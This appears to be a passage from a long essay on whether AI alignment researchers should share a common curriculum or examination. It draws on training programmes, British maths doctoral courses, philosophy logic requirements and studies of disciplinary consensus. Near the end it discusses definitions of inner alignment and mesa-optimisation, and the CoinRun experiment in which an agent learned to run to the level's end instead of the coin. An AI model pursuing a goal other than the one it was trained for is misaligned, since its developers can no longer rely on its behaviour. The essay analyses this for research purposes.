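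In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judged that none of the five had become an independent researcher with a radically different agenda, which was his target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt the need to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi had no plans for a second cohort.

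The participants published around 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though he also received negative feedback. Some participants had already been working on alignment when they joined.

Shimi thought his recruitment was partly to blame. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so most applicants were similar in many ways. He wrote that he was never going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. Refine didn't require applicants to pass an examination, but people were much more likely to hear about it if they already belonged to communities where the Sequences are popular. A linguist might have found a public syllabus more easily than a message in a private chat group.

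He also came to think the participants had needed more common teaching. If he were starting again, he would put more emphasis on explicit exercises, a quick tour of existing research, and trying early on to find holes in people's models of alignment. He expected that participants who understood the problem well from the start would have got far more out of his mentoring, because he would have spent less effort translating between their ideas and the problem. Advocates of a common background make a similar argument about mentors' time.

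Refine is therefore weak support for the view that a fixed path drives away original thinkers. It had only five participants and no comparison group, and Shimi asked a great deal of them in three months. Its failure doesn't show that an examination would be harmless, either. A sociologist who had to prove the result about the checker before anyone would talk to her would probably do something else. That would be much less of a problem if mentors used the examination to decide what to teach her rather than whether to admit her.

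A related worry is that people with the same training will make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in an argument. If they notice things independently, the chance that at least one of them will find it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). If their training is so similar that they all notice it or all miss it, the chance is only 20 per cent. Kuhn similarly suggested that when scientists share values such as simplicity but apply them differently, this may spread their community's risks, because some members will back a new theory while others stay with the old one. But reviewers also need enough common background to recognise a flaw once somebody points it out.

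### The cost in time

Shimi also ended Refine because he had come to suspect that training new researchers was a way of leaving the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That could make sense if advanced AI was a long way off, because each generation could train a larger one. With less time, he thought he would do better to work on the question himself.

He was writing about an incubator, but his argument applies more strongly to an examination that takes years to prepare for. Harvard's students have until their second year to pass their qualifying examination. In the two years an alignment theorist might spend preparing, she could complete ten MATS fellowships or eight programmes the length of Refine.

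How much the delay matters depends on how many years of useful research she would otherwise have had. If she had T years, two years of study would leave her with T − 2, so her yearly output would have to rise by a factor of T/(T − 2) to make up for the delay. She would need to become 25 per cent more productive if she had ten years and 67 per cent more productive if she had five, and with three years she would have to triple her output. With two years or less, no improvement would be enough.

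This calculation overstates the time an examination takes up, because theorists have to learn a good deal of mathematics anyway. Dovetail's fellows spent most of their three months catching up, with no examination to prepare for. Only the extra study should be counted against an examination. If it added three months to what a theorist would have learned regardless, and she had five years, she would need to become only about 5 per cent more productive to make up for it. A recent mathematics graduate might need no preparation and could sit the paper in an afternoon.

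Urgency can also be a reason to examine people. Kuhn noted that scientists can usually choose problems they expect to solve, while engineers and many doctors have to work on urgent problems with whatever tools they have. Alignment theorists are more like the doctors. Medical schools still examine their students despite the urgency of illness, because a doctor's mistakes can do a lot of harm. A false proof that a system is safe might do harm too, although other theorists could check it first, whereas a patient usually can't check a prescription.

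The argument from time is therefore strong against a broad examination on the Harvard model, which would cover several subjects that most alignment theorists never use, but much weaker against a short test in probability and proof.

### What entry tasks can replace

Programmes that train alignment theorists already have ways of choosing people. MATS, which rejects the great majority of applicants, asks those applying to its theory track to show hard formal work, and Refine gave applicants a work task before deciding. Some universities similarly now let doctoral students write a research paper instead of taking an examination.

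A work sample has the advantage of resembling the job. If a mentor wants someone who can turn a vague idea into a theorem, she can ask applicants to try it. She can also choose a task from her own research agenda, so a specialist in singular learning theory doesn't have to test applicants on Gödel's theorems.

Wentworth's training exercises in *MATS Models* suggest what such tasks could look like, though he didn't design them for selection. In one, people read a program and estimate how long each part will take to run, assuming a billion cycles a second. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes about two billion additions and multiplications, or about two seconds at one operation per cycle. Anyone can check the estimate by running the program. Modern processors do many operations per cycle, so a good matrix program would finish much sooner, and an applicant's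 explanation of why would be useful evidence of their ability.

Another exercise is to find three examples of a stable equilibrium that don't resemble any you have thought of before. Wentworth likes it because it adjusts to what people know, since someone who has seen more examples has to look for stranger ones. For the same reason, it would be a poor examination question, because people's scores would not be comparable. A beginner might offer a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which an expert would already have thought of.

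A third exercise asks people to design a quick experiment that shows them something useful about a system, beyond the answer to one yes-or-no question. Wentworth found that this exercise depended heavily on his own feedback, and another mentor might well prefer different experiments. The exercise would tell Wentworth what he wanted to know about an applicant, but someone who had never met Wentworth couldn't do much with the result.

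Entry tasks have to exclude people because there are so few places. They can also make people study, if applicants know roughly what the task will cover. An applicant learns about gaps in her knowledge only if the mentor sends comments, and most of the time spent writing them would go to people who won't get in. General advice to submit hard formal work gives her less to study than a list of topics and past exam papers would.

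Entry tasks do worst at certification. Other theorists can usually see that someone got into a programme and reasonably conclude that one mentor thought well of her, but they can't tell whether she got in because of her skill in probability, her writing or an interesting idea about markets. Unsuccessful applicants have no result to show, even though many of them may know the mathematics well.

Letting people try several times also has a drawback, because more weak applicants get through. Suppose a mentor's task and a common examination each fail 40 per cent of strong applicants and pass 10 per cent of weak ones. If applicants try four mentors, who have plenty of places and judge independently, fewer than 3 per cent of the strong applicants will fail with all four (0.4⁴), but 34 per cent of the weak ones will pass with at least one (1 − 0.9⁴).

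If one applicant in five is strong, 60 per cent of those who pass the examination on a single attempt will be strong, compared with about 41 per cent of those accepted by at least one of the four mentors. Private tasks therefore give talented people a better chance of being accepted somewhere, but an acceptance is weaker evidence of talent to strangers, who do not see the three rejections. An examination with unlimited retakes would have the same weakness unless the examiners published the number of attempts.

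Mentors can partly make up for this by recommending people to one another. A commenter on the retrospective Conjecture published had the impression that MATS strongly favoured applicants with past AI safety work or connections in the field. The commenter thought this made sense, because past work and endorsements are useful signals. But an endorsement is only useful to someone who knows and trusts the endorser, and the outsiders Shimi was trying to reach are the applicants least likely to have one.

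Work that applicants do at home has also become harder to rely on, since an AI system may have written the proof. A mentor can respond by asking the applicant to explain the proof in an interview, then changing one of its assumptions. The mentor would learn a lot from the answer, but other theorists could learn from it only if the mentor wrote down what she had asked and what the applicant had managed without help.

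She could publish that record, with the applicant's permission, as a modest kind of certificate. At present she has little reason to, because the extra work would mostly benefit other mentors and she would need a new question for the next applicant.

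## Evidence on whether examinations produce a shared background

The idea of examining alignment theorists comes from older subjects, where departments supposedly agree on a core and test every student on it. Harvard's mathematics department does roughly that. British mathematics departments had no such common standard, and in the 2000s reviewers from abroad criticised them for training doctoral students too narrowly. Philosophy departments in the United States mostly agreed that their students needed formal logic, but some have since stopped requiring it.

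### British mathematics and its taught course centres

*An International Review of UK Research in Mathematics* (2004) compared British mathematics with the rest of the world's. An international panel wrote it for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the largest funder of mathematics doctorates in Britain, and the Council for the Mathematical Sciences, which represents the mathematical learned societies. The report praised the research and called Britain a world leader in number theory, geometry and topology, but criticized the doctorate. British students finished in about three years, and new PhDs usually had less breadth and experience than their peers from other countries, so they had difficulty competing for research fellowships and academic posts.

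The panel attributed much of this to time. Research councils gave students little or no money after the third year, and some universities told the panel they were penalised when a funded student took longer. The panel also thought that school mathematics had become weaker, so students knew less when they started. These differences make it hard to say what an examination would have changed. A student with an extra year might learn more mathematics even without being tested on it, and the panel itself recommended that most students take four years.

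EPSRC responded by putting £2.9 million over five years into six taught course centres, through which universities shared the teaching of doctoral students. The universities added about £4 million. Cambridge stayed out because it already expected its doctoral applicants to have reached the standard of Part III, its one-year taught master's course. About 750 students a year used the centres, which the consultancy DTZ evaluated for EPSRC. DTZ's *Review of EPSRC Mathematical Sciences Taught Course Centres* (2010) gives a slightly milder summary of the 2004 panel's view, which is that the standard of the British doctorate remained high but its holders lacked breadth.

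The centres taught very different programmes. The Scottish one offered the same eight streams every year, including algebra, pure analysis and probability. Each stream had 40 hours of lectures, and the centre strongly expected most first-year students to take three. A centre called MAGIC, which linked 19 universities by video, offered about 30 shorter courses and changed many of them from year to year.

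If two Scottish students each choose three of the eight streams at random, the chance that they share none is about 18 per cent (5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6), and on average they share 1.1 streams, or 45 hours out of 120. If two MAGIC students each choose six of 30 courses at random, and the courses last 15 hours on average, they share about 18 hours out of 90. Real students don't choose at random. Two algebraists would probably both take algebra, while an algebraist and a statistician might never attend the same lecture. All of these students would learn more mathematics than they needed for their theses, though often in different areas.

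DTZ surveyed 230 students and 158 supervisors. Most students said their courses had mainly covered parts of their discipline outside their own research, and nearly all expected to have broader knowledge as a result. DTZ concluded that the centres were achieving their aim, if the aim was to teach students about their discipline beyond their thesis area. But it hadn't assessed the quality of the training, and students' expectations are fairly weak evidence that their knowledge will be broader. DTZ also found that students sometimes picked courses close to their thesis topics, and that some courses were too specialised to broaden the knowledge of most people who took them.

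Test results would have been better evidence, but the centres had few. Only the Scottish centre made formal assessment compulsory. Its lecturers set between two and four assignments for each stream, and universities considered the grades when they reviewed students at the end of the first year. The centre for operational research had students work through a task together at the end of each residential course. At the other four centres, departments or students decided whether to do the assessments, and in London students completed about a third of them in 2009/10. DTZ recommended that all the universities commit to formal assessment. It expected this to improve attendance and get students to revise, though it doubted that formal examinations were appropriate for doctoral students.

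Statistics came close to having a common syllabus without a common examination. The statistics centre taught eight fixed modules in four residential weeks, and 33 universities were involved in 2009/10. DTZ thought this amounted to a national standard, although three other centres also taught some statistics. It found nothing close to a national standard in pure and applied mathematics. The residential weeks may also have helped create common ground, since each student could see who else attended.

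A second international panel visited in December 2010. The draft of its report, EPSRC's *International Review of Mathematical Sciences* (2011), credits the taught course centres with broadening students' knowledge beyond their thesis topics. The panel was unhappy that rules on attendance and assessment varied between departments, because some students took no advantage of the courses. It also found that most people with British doctorates were still not trained well enough to compete for academic jobs internationally. At a few of the lunches where panel members met young researchers, none of the postdocs or junior lecturers had a British PhD. The panel attributed this almost entirely to the richer mathematical preparation students got abroad.

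This result mostly reflects the system before the courses began, so it is weak evidence against courses without a common examination. The first students to use the centres were only finishing their third year in 2010, so the postdocs at those lunches belonged to earlier cohorts. Some of the strongest British graduates may also have been working abroad, since the 2004 panel thought that many talented people had to leave to find a suitable post. The foreign postdocs came from several systems, and the second panel didn't distinguish systems with qualifying examinations from those without.

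EPSRC tightened the rules anyway. *Broadening Training Through Taught Course Centres* (Blackstone, 2011), a letter to heads of department from the manager of EPSRC's mathematics funding, required EPSRC-funded students to take at least 100 hours of courses from October 2011. The courses could not be directly related to the thesis, and departments had to test students' understanding by "structured examination or assessment". Departments could exempt students who were already well qualified, and had to agree the form of assessment with their taught course centre.

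EPSRC had thus made testing compulsory without setting a common syllabus. One student could satisfy the rule with probability and fluid mechanics, and another with logic and topology. Their supervisors would know that both had studied something beyond their own topics, as the 2004 panel had wanted, but neither student could assume that the other had studied the same material. The London Mathematical Society's *Doctoral Training in Mathematics in the UK* describes the goal as being comfortable with "the main ideas of a wide spectrum of mathematics", but two professors who agreed with that goal could still write quite different examination papers.

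British mathematics research did well throughout this period, and the 2010 panel found world-leading researchers in every subfield it considered. So a subject can evidently prosper without putting all its doctoral students through the same examination. However, Britain was hiring many mathematicians trained abroad, and the panel thought it risky to rely on them. The centres also benefited lecturers. According to EPSRC's review, lecturers at seven Scottish universities started working together to prepare the courses and later began to collaborate on research.

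### Logic as philosophy's common requirement

Formal logic was the most likely candidate for a common technical core among philosophers in the United States in 2004. In *The Status of Logic in Philosophy II*, Zach (2004) counted the logic requirements at the 50 highest-ranked American doctoral programmes and found that every programme had one of some kind. He contradicted this by writing that students at Arizona could avoid logic, though his later table lists Arizona as having a requirement whose content he couldn't establish.

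Fifteen programmes, including those at Harvard and MIT, required only an introductory course in which students learn to write formal proofs. Seventeen required students to prove theorems about logic itself, such as the compactness theorem for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". The theorem states that if the sentences in every finite part of a collection can all be true together, then so can all the sentences in the collection.

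The compactness theorem implies that no sentence of first-order logic means "there are only finitely many things". Suppose there were such a sentence, F. For every number n, there is also a sentence stating that there are at least n things. Any finite part of the collection containing F and all these sentences can be true, because a finite world can be made large enough. By compactness, the whole collection can then be true together. But then there would be infinitely many things while F was true, which is impossible.

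The comments under Zach's post suggest that not everyone who met such a requirement could give this proof. Zach had listed Pittsburgh among the places where one semester covered completeness, undecidability and incompleteness, but a reader quoted a course description in which the lecturer would get to incompleteness only "if we have time". A former student at Wisconsin said that his class had spent almost the whole semester on one of Gödel's theorems, and thought that another lecturer covered more topics in the same course. Zach's *Formal Logic and Philosophy III* (2004), a table of requirements at 36 departments, also shows how much choice students could have. At the University of Massachusetts, they could meet the requirement with a course in either modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) or formal semantics.

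Students could also acquire more common background than their departments required. Marc Moffett, a philosopher who had been a graduate student at Colorado, commented that an introductory logic course met the requirement there, but students in metaphysics and epistemology knew they needed advanced logic for their research and for the job market. Most took several courses, and demand exceeded what the department could teach. In Moffett's account, the expectations of future colleagues and employers influenced students more than the formal requirement did.

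Logic requirements seem to have been rarer in Britain, where Zach found a reference to one only at the London School of Economics. Peter Smith of Cambridge told him that British doctorates usually had no taught component, and that quite a few people with minimal logic had been getting jobs in British departments, which made it harder to persuade colleagues to keep serious logic courses in the undergraduate syllabus. If Smith was right, a shared background can wear away over a generation, because people who never learned a subject later decide whether students have to learn it.

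### What every philosopher should know

In 2023 Yale's philosophy department replaced its graduate logic requirement with one in formal methods, which students can meet with a course in a subject such as logic, probability, statistics or game theory. *Yale Philosophy Grad Program Replaces Logic with Formal Methods in Its Requirements*, an article on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reports that the department had allowed such alternatives since 2017. One commenter wrote that he had met the old requirement in the 1980s by taking computer science, with special permission, and came to regret it because he then had to spend a lot of time teaching himself logic.

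Joshua Knobe, who announced the change, had argued in 2016 that departments were teaching the wrong mathematics. Many philosophers of mind and moral psychologists rely on experiments, but they had learned theorems about models of first-order logic, such as the compactness theorem, and did not understand correlation coefficients. For example, someone who reads that two psychological measures have a correlation of 0.3 should know that a straight-line prediction of one from the other accounts for only 9 per cent of its variance (0.3²).

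Liam Kofi Bright of the London School of Economics objected more broadly in 2019 that philosophers very rarely offer arguments that are both meant to be deductively valid and complicated enough to need formal logic. They usually give considerations that together make a conclusion more plausible, and probability is a better tool for assessing those. Probability matters even when an argument is valid. If an argument has five independent premises, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵), so a student who checks only the logic could be far too confident in the conclusion.

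Defenders of the requirement had two main replies. One commenter under the Daily Nous report described predicate logic as a foreign language that authors occasionally slip into, leaving readers who don't know it stuck. Another thought its real value lay in the idea of truth in a model, which philosophers use as a reference point when they discuss how language or thought represents the world. He argued that a student without that idea couldn't follow contemporary debates about representation at all. Both replies are about being able to read what colleagues write, so Bright's objection, which concerns making better arguments, doesn't really apply to them.

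Much of the disagreement was over how much logic this takes. One participant thought the essential part would fit into two to four weeks, but that most students would forget it almost immediately unless they spent a semester using it. Another answered that students would also use it in a good formal methods course, since they would work with quantifiers ("all" and "some") throughout. Testing students from both kinds of course a year later could settle this, but the participants relied on their memories of graduate school.

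Required courses also competed for space in the timetable. One commenter listed reasonable requirements that added up to 14 courses: three in history, one in each of six main areas, logic, statistics, two foreign languages, and something continental or non-Western. Students at the commenter's university could take only 12 courses in their first two years. An economist suggested copying economics, where coursework mostly covers methods and what every economist should know. Someone replied that it would be hard to find any agreement on what every philosopher should know.

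The history and philosophy of science programme at Pittsburgh has a reasonable compromise. All students must know basic symbolic logic, including first-order predicate logic, and then take a further formal course related to their research or career goals, such as set theory, statistics or programming. Even the logic requirement is disputed. One commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2023) called the programme's rule "eminently sensible", but the next called symbolic logic "the most overrated idea in philosophy since Plato's Forms".

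### Papers in place of examinations

Some philosophy departments have examinations that no longer test common knowledge. Boston College's *Doctoral Comprehensive Exam* consists of a research paper and a dissertation proposal. The student defends the paper orally before a board, which also examines her on six to ten authors or texts from the history of philosophy. She agrees on this list with her supervisor, choosing works that raise difficulties for her own thesis. Two students in the same year could therefore have lists that do not overlap.

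At the University of Oregon, both comprehensive examinations are written projects. The first is a historical paper of 7,500 to 10,000 words that a committee thinks suitable for publication, and the second is a review of 50 to 100 sources for the dissertation. Students must also pass a course in advanced logic, one in each of four philosophical traditions and one in each of three historical periods, though they can choose among several courses for most of these requirements. As at Santa Cruz, any background the students share comes mainly from these courses.

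Even a logic requirement can be tailored to each student. The University of Memphis's *Logic Research Tool* describes an assessment in which students write a paper on a topic in philosophical logic connected with their own research, such as counterfactuals or possible worlds. It recommends the same textbook to everyone, so students may share some preparation. But a good paper on counterfactuals shows very little about a student's grasp of the other topics. George Mason University has likewise replaced an examination with a paper that students write over a semester.

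Departments have a reason to prefer papers, since philosophers get jobs by publishing them. *Why Do Philosophy PhD Programs Even Exist?* (Lam 2025) is a fictional dialogue about the purpose of the degree, based on several years of Lam's conversations with colleagues. One character, who teaches at a less prestigious department, says it plans everything, including the kind of examinations it sets, around getting students published and hired. Among real departments, Boston College and Oregon both ask for a paper of publishable quality.

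Departments can still use a paper to exclude students. Boston College lets students who fail resubmit once, and at Oregon a student whose paper is rejected can be asked to leave the programme after a two-thirds vote of the faculty. A paper also gives students a deadline and lets a supervisor judge whether they can do research. So departments that switch from examinations to papers can keep nearly everything they used examinations for, except the assurance that students know the same things. These departments evidently thought the change was worth that loss, or that their courses already provided enough common knowledge.

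### What the research on examinations measures

The little research on qualifying examinations, such as Basir and Burkholder's study of physics faculty, is mostly about selection. Unfair selection is a good reason to reform an examination, but students could consider an examination fair and still have little knowledge in common after taking it.

Researchers could also study predictive validity, meaning how well examination results predict later success. This is difficult to measure because students who fail often have to leave. Suppose 80 out of 100 students pass and 60 per cent of them write a good thesis, while only 30 per cent of the other 20 would have done so. The examination was a useful guide, but the department never sees those 20 theses. It can compare high and low scorers among the students who passed, but they are more alike than the original 100, so the examination will probably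 look less informative than it was.

Even a perfect study of whether examination scores predict research success wouldn't show whether students had a shared background. An examination might identify the hardest workers, who then did well in research despite forgetting everything they had revised. Or it might get every student to learn the same material equally well, which would give them the common knowledge its designers wanted but make their scores almost identical and therefore useless for prediction. Harvard's comment that passing early is a poor guide to the quality of a dissertation is therefore not evidence against the value of its examination as a source of common background.

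Two students can also pass the same examination with less than half the material in common. Harvard's students need two thirds of the marks in each subject. Suppose two of them each know exactly two thirds of the material, and what one knows is independent of what the other knows. They then have four ninths of it in common, or 44 per cent. If each later forgets half of what she knew, again independently, the overlap falls to one ninth. In practice it would be considerably larger, because everyone revises the central theorems and people tend to remember what they keep using. But an algebraist and an analyst keep using different things, so by the time they need to talk, they will have forgotten some of what they shared at the examination.

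A direct test would give students the same unannounced questions two or three years after their coursework, in departments with a common examination and in similar ones without. The researchers would need to know what the students could do on arrival, since Harvard admits people who have already studied much of its syllabus. They would then count how many questions any two students could both answer, not just compare average scores. To test for common ground, they could also ask each student to guess which questions the others had got right.

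Britain had a good opportunity in 2010 to test whether a common set of courses gives students a shared background. Scottish students were taking assessed courses from a fixed list of eight, while students at MAGIC's universities chose from about 30 that kept changing, and their departments decided whether to assess the students. The two groups differed in other ways, and neither had a single examination that everyone sat. But a two-hour test given to both groups would have shown whether the Scottish students had more mathematics in common. DTZ couldn't learn this by asking them how broad they expected their knowledge to become.

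## Evidence on whether a shared background improves supervision and communication

A common syllabus takes a lot of work to agree on and teach, so it is worthwhile only if it helps people supervise students and follow one another's research. Sociologists of science have compared disciplines on a similar question since 1972, when Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon published a survey of university departments in the *American Sociological Review*. They asked professors and department heads in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science to rank those four fields, plus biology, economics and psychology, by how much consensus each had about its laws, theories and methods.

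### Consensus and communication in other disciplines

Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, reviews this survey and the two decades of research that followed it. Respondents largely agreed on the ranking, which put the physical sciences above the social sciences. The social scientists also reported less agreement in their own fields about what courses should cover and what a graduate degree should require.

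Lodahl and Gordon found that scientists in high-consensus fields wanted and used more graduate assistants. They thought consensus gave these fields "an accepted and shared vocabulary", which would make it easier to delegate. A chemist can ask a new assistant to measure a reaction's speed at three temperatures and expect roughly the right experiment. A political scientist who wants an assistant to mark the populist passages in 200 speeches must first explain which definition of populism she means.

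There are other explanations for the assistants, though. Experiments take many people to run, and physical science departments could better afford to hire them. Lodahl and Gordon found that these departments had much more money than social science departments, even after allowing for size and quality.

The ranking may also be unreliable. Pfeffer points out that surveys like this may measure how much consensus people think a field has rather than how much it actually has. Prestige might influence the answers too. Evans, Gomez and McFarland, in *Paradigmaticness of Disciplines*, cite the 1972 survey as evidence that academics consistently give the natural sciences higher status than the social sciences. A sociologist who knew little about chemistry might have ranked it near the top because of its status.

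Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by measuring things that don't depend on opinion. Salancik, Staw and Pondy reasoned in 1980 that people in a high-consensus field should need fewer words, because they spend less time defining terms. They and others measured the length of dissertations and their abstracts, as well as the longest chain of prerequisite courses in each department. Fields with longer chains tended to have shorter dissertations and abstracts. A scale based on these measures had a correlation above 0.8 with Lodahl and Gordon's ranking.

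This result is fairly close to what advocates of a common background would hope to see. In fields with long chains of courses, lecturers can rely on what students have already learned, and people seem to explain themselves more briefly. But with only seven fields, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97, even if we treat the fields as a random sample. Some dissertations may also be shorter because of their subject, since a chemist can put a year's results in a table, while a sociologist who has spent a year in a factory has to describe it.

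By this measure, very little of the alignment curriculum builds on earlier courses. BlueDot Impact's courses form a sequence of at most three, and the Fields Institute's graduate course doesn't require an earlier one.

Pfeffer also blames low consensus for high drop-out rates, long degrees and difficulty in teaching doctoral students to tell good theory from bad. He quotes Zammuto and Connolly, who wrote that students of organisations face incompatible theories and inconsistent findings. Experts in such fields often disagree about quality themselves. At major social science journals, two reviewers' recommendations on the same paper correlated at only about 0.25. A student who received both reviews might not learn much about which parts of her paper were good.

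People who can't agree on quality may rely more on connections. Pfeffer and two colleagues found that a university's share of National Science Foundation grants depended more on whether it had someone on the advisory board in low-consensus fields than in high-consensus ones, after they accounted for the size and quality of its departments. Alignment mentors who give weight to endorsements may do so because they also find it hard to agree on quality.

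### A common curriculum or settled knowledge

Physics departments can require classical mechanics before quantum mechanics because physicists agree on both and the second uses ideas from the first. Sociologists who disagree about which theories are right would find it much harder to build such a sequence. Settled knowledge alone may explain both physicists' common courses and their easy communication. If so, giving sociologists a fixed syllabus would do little to improve their communication, except perhaps by making them all familiar with the same disputes.

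It is equally possible that physicists understand one another partly because they took the same courses and spent weeks on the same problem sets. They might do so less well if each had learned the same settled physics in a different order and notation. To find out, we would need to compare fields that have settled knowledge or a common curriculum but not both, or departments in one field that teach different curricula. Physics and sociology differ in both respects, as do chemistry and political science. More pairs like these would make the correlation more precise but no easier to interpret.

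Pfeffer doubts that subject matter fully explains how much researchers in a field agree. He thinks economists agree with one another far more than sociologists do, though both study people. Within the study of organisations, he noticed unusual consensus among population ecologists, who study how populations of organisations grow and die out. They mostly used one statistical method and one computer program, read the same papers and agreed on which problems to tackle next. Some told him they had to publish quickly because other people's work would make theirs obsolete within a year or so.

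His explanation is that people partly create consensus. In high-consensus fields, leading scientists control the journals and professional bodies and impose common standards. His own field's professional association deliberately spread these positions of control among many institutions, which he thought helped keep the field divided.

This gives advocates of a canon some encouragement, because it suggests that alignment theorists needn't wait for consensus to emerge by itself. But the elites in Pfeffer's account decide which papers to publish and whom to appoint, so his examples don't show what a common curriculum would achieve without that power. Scientists can also impose a consensus that turns out to be wrong, and Pfeffer accepts that agreement sacrifices some of the diversity his colleagues valued.

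Following a field over time wouldn't easily separate the causes either. High-consensus fields attract more money, which pays for more research, and that research may settle more questions. If a field introduced a common examination and its members understood each other better ten years later, the cause might be the examination, the extra results, or the growing agreement that had made the examination possible.

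### How "inner alignment" split

Alignment theory is a useful case to examine closely because its researchers can misunderstand each other over a single term. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the definition of inner alignment that most later writers start from. The definition depends on the concept of an optimiser, a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything.

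Training a neural network is a search of this kind, through the network's possible parameters. Training might sometimes produce a network that also searches, perhaps by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the developers' training objective. A network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective, so it can't be inner misaligned in this sense, however badly it behaves.

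*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides a good test case. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before.

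They call this goal misgeneralisation and define it by behaviour. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its path must be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a policy with no goal. They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world, without looking inside the agent. When the agent went to the place where its target had been during training, its path was several million times more probable if it was pursuing a goal.

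Suppose someone examined the CoinRun network and found no search, only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. A reader who had learned the 2019 definition would say that the agent wasn't inner misaligned. A reader who had learned the term from *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), which describes goal misgeneralisation as "a type of inner alignment failure", would say that it was, even if the two agreed about everything the agent did in the game.

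Langosco and colleagues share the first reader's caution. They write that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

The difference matters when someone proposes a solution. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might not need to solve inner alignment if they could stop mesa-optimisers from arising. Suppose a theorist proved that a certain training method never produces a network that searches. She would have removed the problem in the 2019 sense but not in the broad sense, because an agent that had merely learned to move right could still run past the coin. A reviewer who had the broad sense in mind might reject her paper even if the proof was correct.

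Other writers have not all used the term in the same way. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, keeps the 2019 definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses the coin agent but describes goal misgeneralisation only as "related to" inner misalignment. *Outer vs inner misalignment* classes failures as outer if they are due mainly to incorrect training rewards and as inner if they are due mainly to inductive biases. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead a network to learn one solution when several would fit its training equally well.

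The coin agent would probably count as an inner failure on this last definition, since its training rewards were correct. But Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when they placed it randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, without changing the reward or the network's inductive biases. Someone could reasonably say that the main cause of the original failure was the choice of levels, which doesn't fit neatly into either category.

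Looking inside the network might not settle the matter either. The training method uses two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The critic seemed to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor kept moving right. Anyone comparing the agent's objective with the training objective would first have to choose which component to examine.

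### Whether common reading would have helped

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has used "inner alignment" broadly, for any system that stays capable in new circumstances but behaves as if it had a different goal. He knew the narrow definition well, since Hubinger and colleagues thank him for comments on earlier versions of their paper. He and Hubinger also advised the team that ran the coin experiments. So the term can't have ended up with two senses simply because one side hadn't read the other.

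To deal with the confusion, Langosco and colleagues replaced their original term, "objective robustness failure", with "goal misgeneralisation", which Shah had proposed. They did this partly to avoid having two names for one phenomenon. They also list several older terms from discussions of the same worries, including "optimization daemons" and "subsystem reasoning". A newcomer who read those discussions in order would have to learn a lot of vocabulary that people no longer use.

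Some researchers prefer the broad sense because they doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between systems that search and systems that don't. They argue that any AI that does a task well is in some sense optimising for it. Others think there is a real difference between repeating actions that worked before and predicting what each action will lead to. More reading would help each side understand the other's reasons, but choosing between the two views may require a better account of what happens inside neural networks.

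Common reading might still help people who pick up the term second-hand. If everyone had read the 2019 paper and the report of the coin experiments, an author could write "in the 2019 sense" and readers would know what she meant. This would take a few hours of reading and no examination, and it would work even if readers thought the 2019 definition was poor.

Researchers can also be inconsistent in their own use of the terms. In *Pop quiz*, more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified each of two scenarios as outer misalignment, inner misalignment, or ambiguous. A majority called the first outer, and almost all called the second inner. The second scenario was the first with more information added, so anyone who thought the extra information made it clearly inner should have called the first one ambiguous or inner.

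Some people must have given both answers. For example, if six out of ten called the first scenario outer and nine out of ten called the second inner, at least five did both. These researchers presumably knew the literature better than most applicants to a fellowship, so experience doesn't seem to have prevented this. They may just have been naming the most likely cause each time, as a doctor might revise a diagnosis after a blood test, but a careful doctor would have said beforehand that the diagnosis depended on the test.

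Exercises could catch this kind of mistake. An examiner could give candidates both scenarios and mark whether their two answers were compatible, without deciding which definition of inner alignment was correct, so Hubinger and Shah could both get full marks. Candidates would at least learn to say which definition they were using, even if they still disagreed about whether it was useful.

### What training programmes can add

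The coin experiments came out of AI Safety Camp, where people do research in teams. The paper's statement of contributions shows in unusual detail how such a team handles gaps in its knowledge. Two members had the idea independently, and a third suggested the game and designed the coin test. David Krueger joined after the first preprint and proposed the definition that compares the two probabilities. His definition used earlier work by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, who later joined the team and ran the grid world experiment.

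The original team didn't all have to study Orseau's work before they started. When the project needed it, they added someone who knew it and then the person who had developed it. This seems a sensible way to use specialist knowledge, but it works only if somebody recognises that the missing idea exists and can find someone who understands it. The team also already shared a good deal of background, since most of its members could train and test a reinforcement learning agent. This is also only one success, published at a leading machine learning conference, and teams that broke up because their members couldn't follow one another would have left no paper.

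The mentors at Dovetail and Refine reported longer delays, including the three months that Dovetail's fellows spent getting up to speed. Neither mentor had a comparable group of fully prepared participants, so their accounts are good evidence that lack of preparation takes up time but much weaker evidence that a common syllabus would save that time.

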